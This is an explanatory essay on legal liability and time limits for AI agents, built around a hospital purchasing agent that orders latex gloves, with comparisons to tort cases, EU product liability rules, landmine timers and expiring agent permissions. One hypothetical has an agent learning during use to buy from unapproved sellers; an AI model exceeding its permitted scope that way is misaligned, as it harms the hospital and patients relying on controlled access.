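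*Exploding Pagers and the Law*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, concludes that a weapon like the exploding pagers can in principle comply with the rule against indiscriminate weapons. *Well, it Depends*, also from the institute, finds the known facts about the attack too uncertain for a firm judgment. *Was ‘Operation Below the Belt’ Legal?*, from the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group, calls the operation lawful and stresses the difference between military and civilian targets. But that difference cannot settle the Article 7(2) question, because the article makes no exception for traps aimed at fighters.

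Unlike a mine-layer, the attackers chose when the pagers exploded, so they could not claim that a stranger's later act had set them off. But they could not see who was holding each pager or standing beside it, and Roorda notes that it was unclear how many rigged pagers remained in circulation.

### From a careless choice to an injury

People set spring guns and booby-traps to hurt someone. The developer of a purchasing agent does not intend harm, so the patient would probably have to prove negligence or a defect. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, lists five parts of a negligence claim in American law: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. A duty is a legal obligation to take care, and a breach is a failure to meet it.

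Factual cause is usually the simpler of the two links. The court asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's careless act. An injury can have many factual causes, including some that are nobody's fault.

Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends. According to Abungu, American courts ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. Some delay between the act and the injury does not matter much. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

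An intervening act is a choice or event between the original act and the injury that may shift responsibility. In the English case of Scott v Shepherd (1773), Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it put out Scott's eye. Shepherd was still liable, since people can be expected to throw away a lit firework. A later act is more likely to break the link if it is deliberate and unusual, as when the vandal dug up the buried glass.

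In the hospital example, the developer's choice to allow substitution without checking the product codes is a factual cause of the injury. So are the supplier's reuse of the codes and the hospital's failure to replace its administrator. But the patient must also show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury. If the agent had compared each code with the current product description, it would probably have found the word "latex". A monthly email asking the administrator to review the list would probably have failed, because the administrator had left.

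The injury seems foreseeable. A developer of software that buys medical supplies should expect that a wrong item might reach a patient, and that some patients have allergies. The developer doesn't need to have foreseen this particular glove or supplier. The later events affect the claim in different ways, and the table includes two that were not in the original story.

| Later event | Could the developer have expected it? | Likely effect on the claim against the developer |
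|---|---|---|
| The administrator leaves and nobody takes over | Yes, because staff change jobs | The hospital shares the blame, but the link survives |
| The supplier reuses old product codes | Probably, because suppliers sometimes do | The link survives |
| A nurse reads "latex" on the box, knows about the allergy and uses the gloves anyway | Hardly | It may break the link |
| A criminal alters the supplier's catalogue to injure patients | Only if there had been signs of such attacks | It may break the link |

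The developer might therefore remain liable but pay only part of the damages. Many American states divide damages by each party's share of the fault, and a jury could well assign the hospital a large share for leaving the agent unwatched for seventeen months.

### The Morris worm

Courts have already dealt with an author who lost control of a running program. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) onto the early internet. He wanted to show weaknesses in computer security and meant the worm to use very little of each computer's capacity.

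The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would defend their machines by making them falsely report that they did, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often it would check. Copies piled up, and computers around the country crashed or stopped responding. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

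A jury convicted Morris under a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. On appeal, he argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access. In United States v Morris (1991), a federal appeals court disagreed and upheld the conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The case does not make everyone who writes a runaway program a criminal, because Morris had no permission to enter those computers, whereas a hospital that installs a purchasing agent has agreed to run it. The judges did not have to decide whether Morris had been negligent, though negligence would probably have been easy to find. He knew that copies could accumulate, since he had written a rule about it, but he guessed the rate and got it wrong. A developer that guesses at an agent's spending limit or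 number of retries takes a similar risk.

### The duty to deal with a danger you created

Morris tried to stop the worm. The law sometimes requires people to try to stop a harm they started, even if they had done nothing wrong up to that point. The leading English case is R v Miller (1983). James Miller, who was squatting in an empty house, fell asleep holding a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire.

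Miller argued that he had not started the fire deliberately or recklessly, and that failing to put it out was not a crime. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock held that people who realize they have created a danger must do what they can to counteract it. Miller could have done this by calling for help, without fighting the fire himself.

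Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts applies a similar idea to claims for compensation. Someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if the conduct broke no legal duty. For example, a careful driver who skids on unexpected ice and knocks a pole across the road cannot simply drive away. The duty covers only harm of a type characteristic of the conduct, so it does not extend to every remote consequence. The Restatement is not a statute, so each state's courts decide whether to follow it.

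Suppose the developer of the hospital agent took every reasonable precaution before the release, but hears in early 2029 of similar mix-ups at other hospitals. The agent still orders from the same kind of list, so the risk is continuing, and ordering the wrong item is characteristic of an agent that substitutes supplies. Under section 39, the patient could argue that the developer then had to add the check, or at least warn its customers. The developer might reply that the supplier created the danger by reusing the codes. That reply is weak, because the delivery would not have included latex gloves if the agent had not ordered from an old list.

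How much a developer must know before it has to act is less clear. One vague complaint among thousands may justify only a closer look, whereas several detailed reports of the same mistake call for a repair or a warning. The patient also has a practical reason to rely on this duty, because it places the developer's failure in 2029 rather than 2027. That could matter where the time limit for suing runs from the original sale.

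### Must the developer foresee how the agent will fail?

The failure in the hospital example is easy to understand once you see the list of codes, but other failures may be much harder to explain. Abungu describes a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly lowers a heart patient's priority, causing the patient's death. The developer might argue that the mistake arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable company could have predicted it.

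Some scholars take this argument seriously. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee asks how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee a system's behaviour when its builders cannot. Others, including Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, think it should be enough that the developer could foresee the general type of harm. Abungu notes that judges could reach different conclusions about the same accident.

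Abungu agrees with Weil and Herbosch, and adds a reason for holding developers to the broader test. Developers choose neural networks over simpler, more transparent programs because the networks perform better, and they give agents goals instead of writing a rule for every situation. Abungu argues that the resulting unpredictability should not excuse developers from liability, because they accepted it to get better performance.

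This argument is only partly convincing. A simple decision tree may be easy to inspect, but it could not do most of what customers want from an agent, so the developer's real choice may have been whether to offer the product at all. Companies also spend heavily on research into how their models work, although Abungu considers this a reaction to a problem they created. The argument is stronger when applied to the agent's permissions, because even a developer that cannot explain the model's reasoning can require a doctor's approval before the agent postpones heart surgery.

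Abungu's main proposal is that courts, when deciding duty, should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction as foreseeable. A judge decides duty, often before any trial, and American states treat foreseeability at this stage in different ways. Oregon in effect presumes it. Iowa and Nebraska start by presuming a duty, but strong policy reasons can defeat it. New York looks closely at the facts of each case, so a judge there might dismiss the heart patient's claim because nobody could have predicted that particular scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the family's claim could continue to breach and proximate cause.

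Abungu argues that the proposal would not make developers liable for everything, even though almost any accident involving an agent is a misuse, a misalignment or a malfunction. The proposal covers only personal injury and settles only whether the developer had a duty to take care. The family must still prove that the developer was careless and that the death was close enough to the risk the developer created. A developer that tested and monitored its agent properly could win.

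That reply answers the claim about unlimited liability, but not the worry about cost. If judges dismiss fewer cases early, developers will have to defend more of them before juries, and may settle weak claims to avoid the expense. The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating also object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that a general duty might still encourage safer designs, and that injured people deserve access to the courts in any case. The broad rule seems reasonable as long as courts take the later stages seriously. If juries began to treat every unexplained failure as proof of carelessness, the rule would in effect become strict liability.

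### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Reports that the law bars this defence are correct, but they may make the law sound broader than it is.

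California's AB 316 expressly allows defendants to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had pressed for this because they feared that courts would read an earlier version as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the full Senate.

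TechNet also warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) rejects this, because an injured person must still prove every part of an existing claim. The committee compares the banned defence to Air Canada's argument in a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such an argument, so the law may change few results.

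Cases will be difficult when the banned argument sounds almost the same as a permitted one. A developer cannot argue that the agent made a decision by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the decision. Judges will have to tell these arguments apart, and a developer with a good lawyer will use the second. If the hospital were in California, the law would stop the developer from blaming the agent for choosing the latex gloves. The developer could still make its stronger arguments, that the supplier's reuse of codes was unforeseeable and that the hospital should have been watching.

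## Time limits on liability for old designs

The patient in the hospital example could have a good claim and still lose it by suing too late. A limitation period is the time a victim has to sue, usually counted from the injury or its discovery. A repose period is a final cut-off counted from the sale or release, so it can expire before anyone is hurt.

### Two clocks on one timeline

Suppose the hospital is in Germany, where European Union rules give victims three years from discovery and ten years from release. The gloves injure the patient in June 2029. The patient assumes a nurse picked up the wrong box, and learns only in September 2030, from the hospital's investigation, that an agent had ordered latex gloves from an old list.

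| Date | Event | Limitation period (3 years from discovery) | Repose period (10 years from release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The developer releases the agent | Not started | Starts |
| June 2029 | The gloves injure the patient | Not started | Running |
| September 2030 | The patient learns about the agent and its developer | Starts | Running |
| September 2033 | | Ends | Running |
| January 2037 | | Over | Ends |

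The patient must sue by September 2033. If the investigation had lasted until September 2036, the limitation period would run until 2039, but the repose period would still end the claim in January 2037.

Lawyers call the principle in the third column the discovery rule. The limitation period starts only when victims know, or reasonably should know, enough to sue, so the rule doesn't protect people who ignore obvious signs. If the hospital had explained everything in a 2029 letter that the patient never opened, a court might well start the period from the date of the letter.

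### Asbestos and the claim that expires before the illness

Clarence Borel began work as an insulation worker in Texas in 1936 and breathed asbestos dust for more than thirty years. In 1969 doctors diagnosed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. He sued the manufacturers the same year but died before the trial. Texas allowed two years for such claims. If that period had started when he was first exposed to the dust, it would have ended in 1938, before he was ill. In Borel v Fibreboard (1973), a federal appeals court applied the discovery rule, which starts the period when the injured person discovers the harm or reasonably should have, and upheld a verdict against the manufacturers.

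The discovery rule can't help a claimant when a second time limit runs from the exposure. The Council of Europe's *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* describes the case of Hans Moor, who worked with asbestos in the 1960s and 70s and last encountered it in 1978. He was diagnosed with cancer in 2004 and sued his former employer in 2005, shortly before he died at 58. His wife and children continued the claim. The Swiss courts rejected it because a ten-year limit had started when the harm was caused, which meant Moor's right to sue had ended by 1988, about sixteen years before his diagnosis.

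The family won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2014. According to Oral's Turkish commentary, *Avrupa İnsan Hakları Mahkemesi ECHR 069 (2014) Sayılı 11.03.2014 Tarihli Kararı*, the judges held that if science shows that a person could not have known of the disease, courts must take that into account when calculating time limits.

It is less clear how far this goes. Switzerland's Federal Court refused to conclude that all absolute limits were now unlawful, or that it had to accept a claim 37 years after the alleged damage, according to a passage of a later judgment published by Letselschade Magazine. That later case concerned a man who had rented a house beside an asbestos plant and died of pleural cancer, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Switzerland* (2024) explains. Switzerland lost again, but the European Court of Human Rights referred to "exceptional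 case circumstances" in *Jann-Zwicker and Jann v. Switzerland* (2024), so the ruling does not condemn every repose period. The Federal Court has since told a lower court to re-examine the family's claim, according to Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling*.

Switzerland has lengthened its absolute limit from ten years to twenty, according to The Swiss Times' *Asbestos victims* (2024). Moor's claim would still have failed, because he was last exposed in 1978 and diagnosed in 2004, after even a twenty-five-year limit would have expired. A longer fixed period helps some victims of slow diseases, but it will always exclude those whose diseases take longer than the limit to appear. Texas's present law sets a fifteen-year repose period for products, but exempts people who were exposed within that period and whose symptoms appeared after it ended.

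### The eighteen-year limit for small aircraft

Under the US Congress' *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, nobody can sue the manufacturer of a small aircraft over an accident that happens more than 18 years after the aircraft's first delivery. The act covers aircraft with fewer than twenty passengers that do not fly scheduled services, according to AVweb's *GARA*, which also lists the exceptions. The manufacturer loses its protection if it misled the aviation regulator or gave a written warranty. People who were not aboard can still sue, and so can passengers on board for emergency medical treatment.

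The exceptions for people on the ground and for emergency patients make sense because neither group chose to fly in an old aeroplane. Hospital patients similarly have no say in which software orders the gloves.

The same act of the US Congress sets a separate 18-year limit for each new part, starting on the day when someone finishes fitting it. Suppose a manufacturer delivered an aeroplane in 1990 and a mechanic fitted a new fuel pump in 2005. If the aeroplane crashes in 2015, it is seven years too late to sue over the design of the wing, but a claim over the pump remains possible. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, defended the law to its members by arguing that an older aircraft is a collection of newer parts attached to an old airframe, so victims of a defective new part would still have someone to sue.

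Congress acted because the industry was collapsing. American deliveries fell from nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979 to about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 by 1993, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). Cessna stopped making piston aircraft, and Piper entered bankruptcy. These figures do not show how much of the decline lawsuits caused, since the United States also had a deep recession in the early 1980s. Manufacturers recovered after the act. *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008), a law review article, found that they were hiring again and selling a sizable number of new light aircraft, though it also describes the frustration of accident victims.

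### Should there be a final cut-off?

If Parfit is right that the passage of time does not in itself lessen responsibility, a repose period needs a practical justification. One is that evidence gets lost. After twenty years, witnesses have died and companies have thrown away their drawings, so a court may be unable to tell a bad design from bad maintenance. This is a good reason to protect the maker of a machine that has had five owners. It is a weaker reason to protect software developers, who can cheaply keep logs and old versions. But a court reconstructing an agent's mistake may also need records from suppliers whose systems no longer exist.

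Insurance is another reason for a time limit. An insurer setting a premium in 2027 cannot easily price injuries in 2047, but with a cut-off it knows when the risk ends. Germany's experience with drug liability suggests that insurers can cope with a good deal of uncertainty. According to GDV (2026), the German insurers' association, drug companies there have been liable since 1976 even for harmful effects that nobody could recognise at release, and must by law arrange financial cover for such claims. A small software firm might find similar cover much harder to afford.

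In the explanatory recitals to the EU's new product liability law, the Council of the European Union gives a third reason for time limits. Products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable forever. But courts can account for rising standards by asking what safety people were entitled to expect at the time. Under the same law, a product is not defective merely because somebody later sells a better one. The real worry is probably that judges will apply today's standards to old products without noticing.

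One objection to a cut-off is that victims can lose a claim before they are hurt. A limitation period bars people who wait too long to sue, but someone injured in 2038 could not have sued before a cut-off in 2036. A cut-off also shifts the cost of the injury to someone else, often the victim. In aviation, the 1994 act moved much of the burden onto other businesses in the industry, according to AVweb.

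These arguments support a cut-off on liability for a durable machine that left the factory long ago, but they are much less persuasive for a hosted agent that the developer still monitors, changes and charges for every month.

### The European Union's periods

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, including software. It applies to products released after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers anything released earlier. Many descriptions give 9 December, the date in the original text before the EU corrected it in May 2026.

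The new directive contains these time rules:

- Victims have three years to sue. The period starts when they know, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that is liable (Article 16).
- The right to compensation ends ten years after the product's release, unless the victim has already sued (Article 17(1)).
- That limit becomes 25 years if the victim could not sue within ten because the injury was slow to appear (Article 17(2)).
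- After a "substantial modification", a new ten-year period starts when the modified product is released (Article 17(1)(b)).

The 25-year period applies only to injuries that are slow to appear, so a person who breathes in a harmful substance in the second year and falls ill in the eighteenth may benefit. If a flaw causes no harm for eleven years and then injures someone in an instant, the victim gets no extension, despite having had even less chance to sue in time. Most injuries from AI agents would probably be sudden ones like this.

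A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states must have theirs in place for this one by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more states had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). On 4 December, Austria still had no government bill before parliament. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person usually can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, and may have to use the older national law for a while.

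### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability through the development risk defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot succeed by showing that its own engineers had not read the research. The court in Borel similarly held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert.

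For a product that leaves its maker's control on the day of sale, the relevant knowledge is what existed on that day. If the manufacturer keeps control, for instance by being able to send updates, the recitals extend the test to the whole period of control. This matters a lot for hosted agents. Suppose that in 2028 researchers first describe a way to corrupt an agent's memory. A developer that released an agent in 2027 and lost all access to it could perhaps use the defence for an injury in 2029. A developer that was still updating the agent probably could not, because by then the defect was discoverable.

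The hospital's developer would struggle to use the defence, because it could have discovered the problem with reused codes by asking a supplier. The defence fits better when a neural network fails in a way that no researcher had seen. But according to the recitals, a company whose design allows a product to start behaving in surprising ways should still answer for any harm that results.

States may remove the defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, that Hungary restricts it for medicines, and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A state that wants a new exception must limit it to specific kinds of product, justify it in the public interest and notify the European Commission. A government could therefore try to exclude the defence for medical AI agents, for example, but could hardly do so for all software.

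### The hospital injury moved to 2038

Now suppose the supplier reuses its codes much later, and the latex gloves injure the patient in June 2038. The hospital is still in Germany. The developer released the agent in January 2027, so the right to compensation under the directive ended in January 2037, seventeen months before the injury. The 25-year period does not apply, because the reaction was immediate. The developer was still running the agent in 2038, and such control can make a manufacturer liable for defects that arise after release, but it does not extend the ten-year limit.

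The result may change if the developer later altered the agent substantially. If an update in June 2030 allowed it to substitute medicines as well as gloves and dressings, and that counted as a substantial modification, a new repose period would run until June 2040 and the patient could sue. The patient would have at most two years to do so, because the new period would end before the usual three years were up.

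The developer would probably object that the fault was in the old glove list, which the update did not change. Under the American aircraft rule this would be a strong argument, since a new part restarts the clock only for that part. The directive appears to restart the clock for the whole product. According to the recitals, substantially modified products are "essentially new products". That reading favours the patient, though no court has yet decided such a case.

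A patient who is too late to claim under the directive may still be able to sue for negligence, because the directive leaves ordinary negligence claims to national law, which sets its own time limits. If the developer ignored reports of mix-ups in 2036, the patient could sue over that later failure, but would have to prove carelessness.

### Do frequent updates keep restarting the clock?

Suppose a developer gives its agent a new model every six months until 2045. If every replacement restarted the repose period, the developer could face claims until 2055, and the period would do little to limit its liability while the product was still on sale. If no replacement restarted it, the developer would be immune to claims starting in January 2037, even if it had replaced every part of the agent since 2027.

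The directive's answer lies between the two, and depends on what each update does. Ordinary updates leave the original period alone. To decide whether an update is a substantial modification, a court first looks to product safety law. If that sets no threshold, the update must meet two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. For the hospital agent, the test might work out like this:

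| Change | Does a new ten-year period start? |
|---|---|
| A security patch | Almost certainly not |
| A new model with the same tasks and permissions | Unclear |
| Permission to substitute medicines | Probably, unless the first risk assessment covered it |
| Learning during use that leads the agent to buy from unapproved sellers | Possibly, from the time its behaviour changed |

The second row matters most because developers replace models so often. A new model might make fewer mistakes but different ones, for example confusing sizes less and materials more. The patient could call this a change in the nature of the hazard. The developer could answer that it had already anticipated regular model changes in its 2027 risk assessment. Taken far enough, this answer would reward a company for writing an assessment vague enough to cover any change. But a patient could also use the assessment to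 show that the developer knew new models might behave differently and should have tested for it.

The recitals treat a substantial change through an AI system's continuous learning as a new release at the time the change is "actually made". A mechanic can record the day a fuel pump was fitted, but an agent's growing willingness to accept odd substitutes may have no single date. Without dated copies of the agent's memory, neither side could prove when the ten years began.

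A US federal appeals court has addressed a simpler version of this question. It treated a flight manual as part of the aircraft, so a manufacturer that revises the manual can restart the 18-year period, AVweb reports. An agent's standing instructions are quite like a manual, except that the agent acts on them directly. By analogy, a developer that rewrote the instructions on substitutes in 2035 would face a new period for those changes, while its older code would keep the original date. This seems fairer than restarting the period for everything or for nothing, but it requires someone to identify which part caused the injury. With an agent that may be impossible, because the mistake can come from a new model reading an old list.

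It might be simpler to start the ten years when the developer gives up control of the agent. A company would then remain liable while it could still correct the product and earn money from it, and would know that its liability would end ten years after it gave up control. But some developers would end support early to start the ten years sooner, leaving hospitals with agents that nobody repairs.

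## Built-in end dates, from self-destructing mines to expiring permissions

A repose period can end a maker's liability for a product that is still dangerous. Designers can limit the danger itself by building a mine or an agent that stops working after a set time. In the 1990s, governments argued over applying this idea to anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off. Amended Protocol II of 1996 limits how long many of these mines may stay active, while the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans them all, including those with timers.

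### The 30-day and 120-day limits

Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of mines over land that no soldier on their side has visited. Under the protocol's Technical Annex, in the text from the United Nations, every anti-personnel mine delivered this way needs two safeguards. Self-destruction means that the mine blows itself up after a set time. Self-deactivation means that it goes dead because an essential part, such as its battery, runs out. Manufacturers must design and build the mines to meet two limits:

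- At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- At most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days, taking both safeguards together.

If an air force drops 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain on day 30, and up to ten may still be able to kill someone on day 120. The annex gives no separate failure rate for the battery back-up, but the two limits imply one. If *b* is the share of back-ups that fail, and the two safeguards fail independently, then 0.10 × *b* = 0.001, so *b* is 1%.

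The two safeguards may not fail independently. Extreme cold, for example, might stop the self-destruct timer and also make the back-up's battery drain more slowly. Suppose the back-up fails in 1% of mines, or 100 out of 10,000. If failures are independent, only ten of those 100 will also have failed to self-destruct, but in the worst case all 100 will have, which is ten times the limit. A manufacturer therefore has to test both safeguards together in the same mine.

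The back-up, a battery that goes flat and disables the mine, can be more reliable than self-destruction because the battery runs down on its own, while self-destruction needs a working timer and fuse. The disabled mine still contains explosive, so somebody has to clear it eventually.

Soldiers may also lay mines by hand without a timer, but only inside a marked and fenced area that they monitor. They must clear the mines before abandoning the area, or hand the job to another state's forces. Some mines that spray fragments in one direction can go unfenced for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close and keeps watch. An army can therefore guard its mines instead of fitting them with timers, but this is less dependable than it sounds, because an army that loses the area to an enemy attack has no duty to monitor or clear it until it regains control.

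### The case for "smart" mines

By contrast, members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, according to the text in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*. The treaty defines these mines by whether a person's presence sets them off, so even a mine that lasts only four hours is banned.

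Supporters of self-destructing mines, which they call "smart" or "non-persistent", think this goes too far. The US Department of War (2025), formerly the Department of Defense, argues in a memo that minefields let US forces slow attackers and steer them to where American weapons can hit them, with fewer soldiers and less ammunition. It considers the risk to civilians acceptable if the mines reliably expire in a time that suits the threat. In 2020, it went further, saying that these safeguards would prevent mines from threatening civilians after a conflict.

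Arithmetic supports part of this case. If a mine-day is one day on which one mine can still injure somebody, 10,000 mines without timers produce 73 million mine-days over twenty years. The same number of mines that only just meet the protocol's limits produce at most about 460,000, a reduction of more than 99%. That total includes 300,000 in the first 30 days, 90,000 over the next 90 days, and about 72,000 from the ten mines that keep working after that.

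Amnesty International USA replies that self-destructing mines are just as indiscriminate. During the first month, either a soldier or a child can set off such a mine, and the timer doesn't prevent that. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, has also rejected the idea of a "safe" mine, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

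Timers may also make armies readier to use mines. The Department of War's memo relies on timers to protect civilians and removes all express geographic limits on where American forces may use mines. An army would have to scatter more than 150 times as many mines to cancel the whole reduction in mine-days, which seems unlikely. But even a few mines can kill people in a village where the army would otherwise have used none. Timers greatly reduce harm after a war, but the better argument for a ban is that it also prevents harm during one.

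### How reliable the timers are

The arithmetic holds only if mines meet the standard. In 2020 the Pentagon put the chance that one of its mines would stay active beyond its set time at six in a million, Good Morning America reported. At that rate, about 42 of the seven million mines then in the American stockpile would outlast their timers, compared with the 7,000 that the protocol's limit would allow.

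Evidence from the 1991 Gulf War is less reassuring. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021), citing Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, says American "smart" mines failed at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported. The effect on civilians is hard to judge, because a mine that fails to blow itself up may still go dead when its battery runs out. If the Pentagon's 2020 figure were wrong by the same factor, nine mines in 10,000 would stay active, just under the protocol's limit of ten.

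That calculation is only an illustration, since mines from 1991 predate the protocol and later ones may be better. But the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that experts still warn of high failure rates. Age is another reason for doubt, because the United States went years without making new mines, and timers and batteries can deteriorate in storage. The Department of War accepts this to some extent, since its memo calls for regular checks on stored mines, particularly their self-destruction and self-deactivation.

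In March 2026 the research group Bellingcat reported that American anti-tank mines appeared to have landed in a village near Shiraz, in Iran. According to CBS News, three weapons experts identified them as BLU-91/B mines, part of a system that only the United States, of the countries in the war, is known to have. Iranian state media said that the devices had killed several people and that some had exploded when people handled them. The American military declined to comment.

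These mines have timers that can be set for four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, but the timers do not always work, according to TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*. Even a working timer is dangerous. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the mine could "spontaneously detonate" near somebody who did not know it was there. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-tank mines. Amended Protocol II requires those scattered by aircraft to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and sets no minimum success rate for them.

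### Why five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The exits leave the treaty with 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

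The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said in a joint statement that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose new weapons. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for changes. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will produce mines.

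Some of the governments' own armed forces had seen little need to leave the treaty. The commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could currently defend itself without leaving, according to ICBL-CMC. Latvia's army had opposed leaving in January 2024. Its commander said that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that watching minefields around the clock would take many people in peacetime. In 2022, Finland's forces did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability. The governments could reply that an army's present needs are a poor guide to a war in ten years, and that producing mines takes time.

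A state that has joined Amended Protocol II must still obey it after leaving the ban. It would have to fence and guard a permanent border minefield and eventually clear it, the burden that worried the Latvian commander. This protection for civilians may lapse during an invasion, because a state that loses control of the minefield is excused from guarding it. The mines would then have no timer and no guards from the state that laid them, although under the protocol the invading forces should protect civilians from them as far as possible.

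Ukraine instead told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, arguing that the invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances under which it joined. ICBL-CMC answers that the treaty does not allow suspension, or withdrawal during an armed conflict, and the other members agreed at their meeting in December 2025. Their position is harsh on a country whose attacker uses mines extensively, but a treaty on weapons of war would achieve little if members could suspend it whenever they were at war.

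### American policy since December 2025

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. President Biden limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2022, although he sent some to Ukraine in late 2024. A Department of War memo has since replaced the 2022 policy with interim rules. Senior regional commanders may now authorise the use of mines in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances without first notifying the defence secretary.

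The interim rules limit a mine's lifetime more strictly than the protocol does. Every mine, whether for people or vehicles and laid by hand or from the air, must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to deactivate itself if that fails. But the rules define a "persistent" mine as one without these mechanisms, so a mine whose mechanisms both fail still counts as non-persistent. The department also wants to look into weapons that soldiers can switch on remotely when a threat is near and off when it has passed.

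Officials had 90 days, until early March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy. A month after the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) still asked what the department's policy was. The interim rules remain in effect until the defence secretary signs a replacement.

### Time limits for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision about each one. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed binding limits on how long such a weapon may operate, as well as on its targets, the area it covers and the scale of its use.

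A time limit matters because the officer who launches a weapon can judge the surroundings only as they are at launch. A weapon that searches a valley for tanks for twenty minutes will probably encounter the situation the officer expected. After three days, families with tractors may have returned to the farms. The limit is therefore useful even when the weapon works perfectly.

No single time limit would suit every weapon. A system that defends a ship against missiles in an empty sea might run safely for weeks, while ten minutes might be too long in a crowded town. A general duty to set a suitable limit would allow for this but leave much to the commander's judgment. States discussed autonomous weapons again in Geneva in the autumn of 2026 (Fruet, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2026), but no treaty in force contains the Red Cross's time limit.

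### Leases, budgets and renewals for agents

For an AI agent, the closest thing to a mine's timer is a lease, a permission that lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. In the hospital example, the suppliers could give the purchasing agent a login that works for 30 days. After that, their systems would reject its orders until a person at the hospital renewed the login. This deals with the problem Ding and colleagues describe, where access tokens remain valid after the consent behind them has ended.

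The reliability of an end date depends on where it is checked. If the agent's own harness has to stop the agent on day 30, the end date depends on that software working, much as a mine's self-destruction depends on a working fuse. If the supplier's system stops accepting the login, the agent loses access even when its own software is faulty, which is more like a mine's battery going flat. A careful developer would use both and try not to rely on the same clock or code for each.

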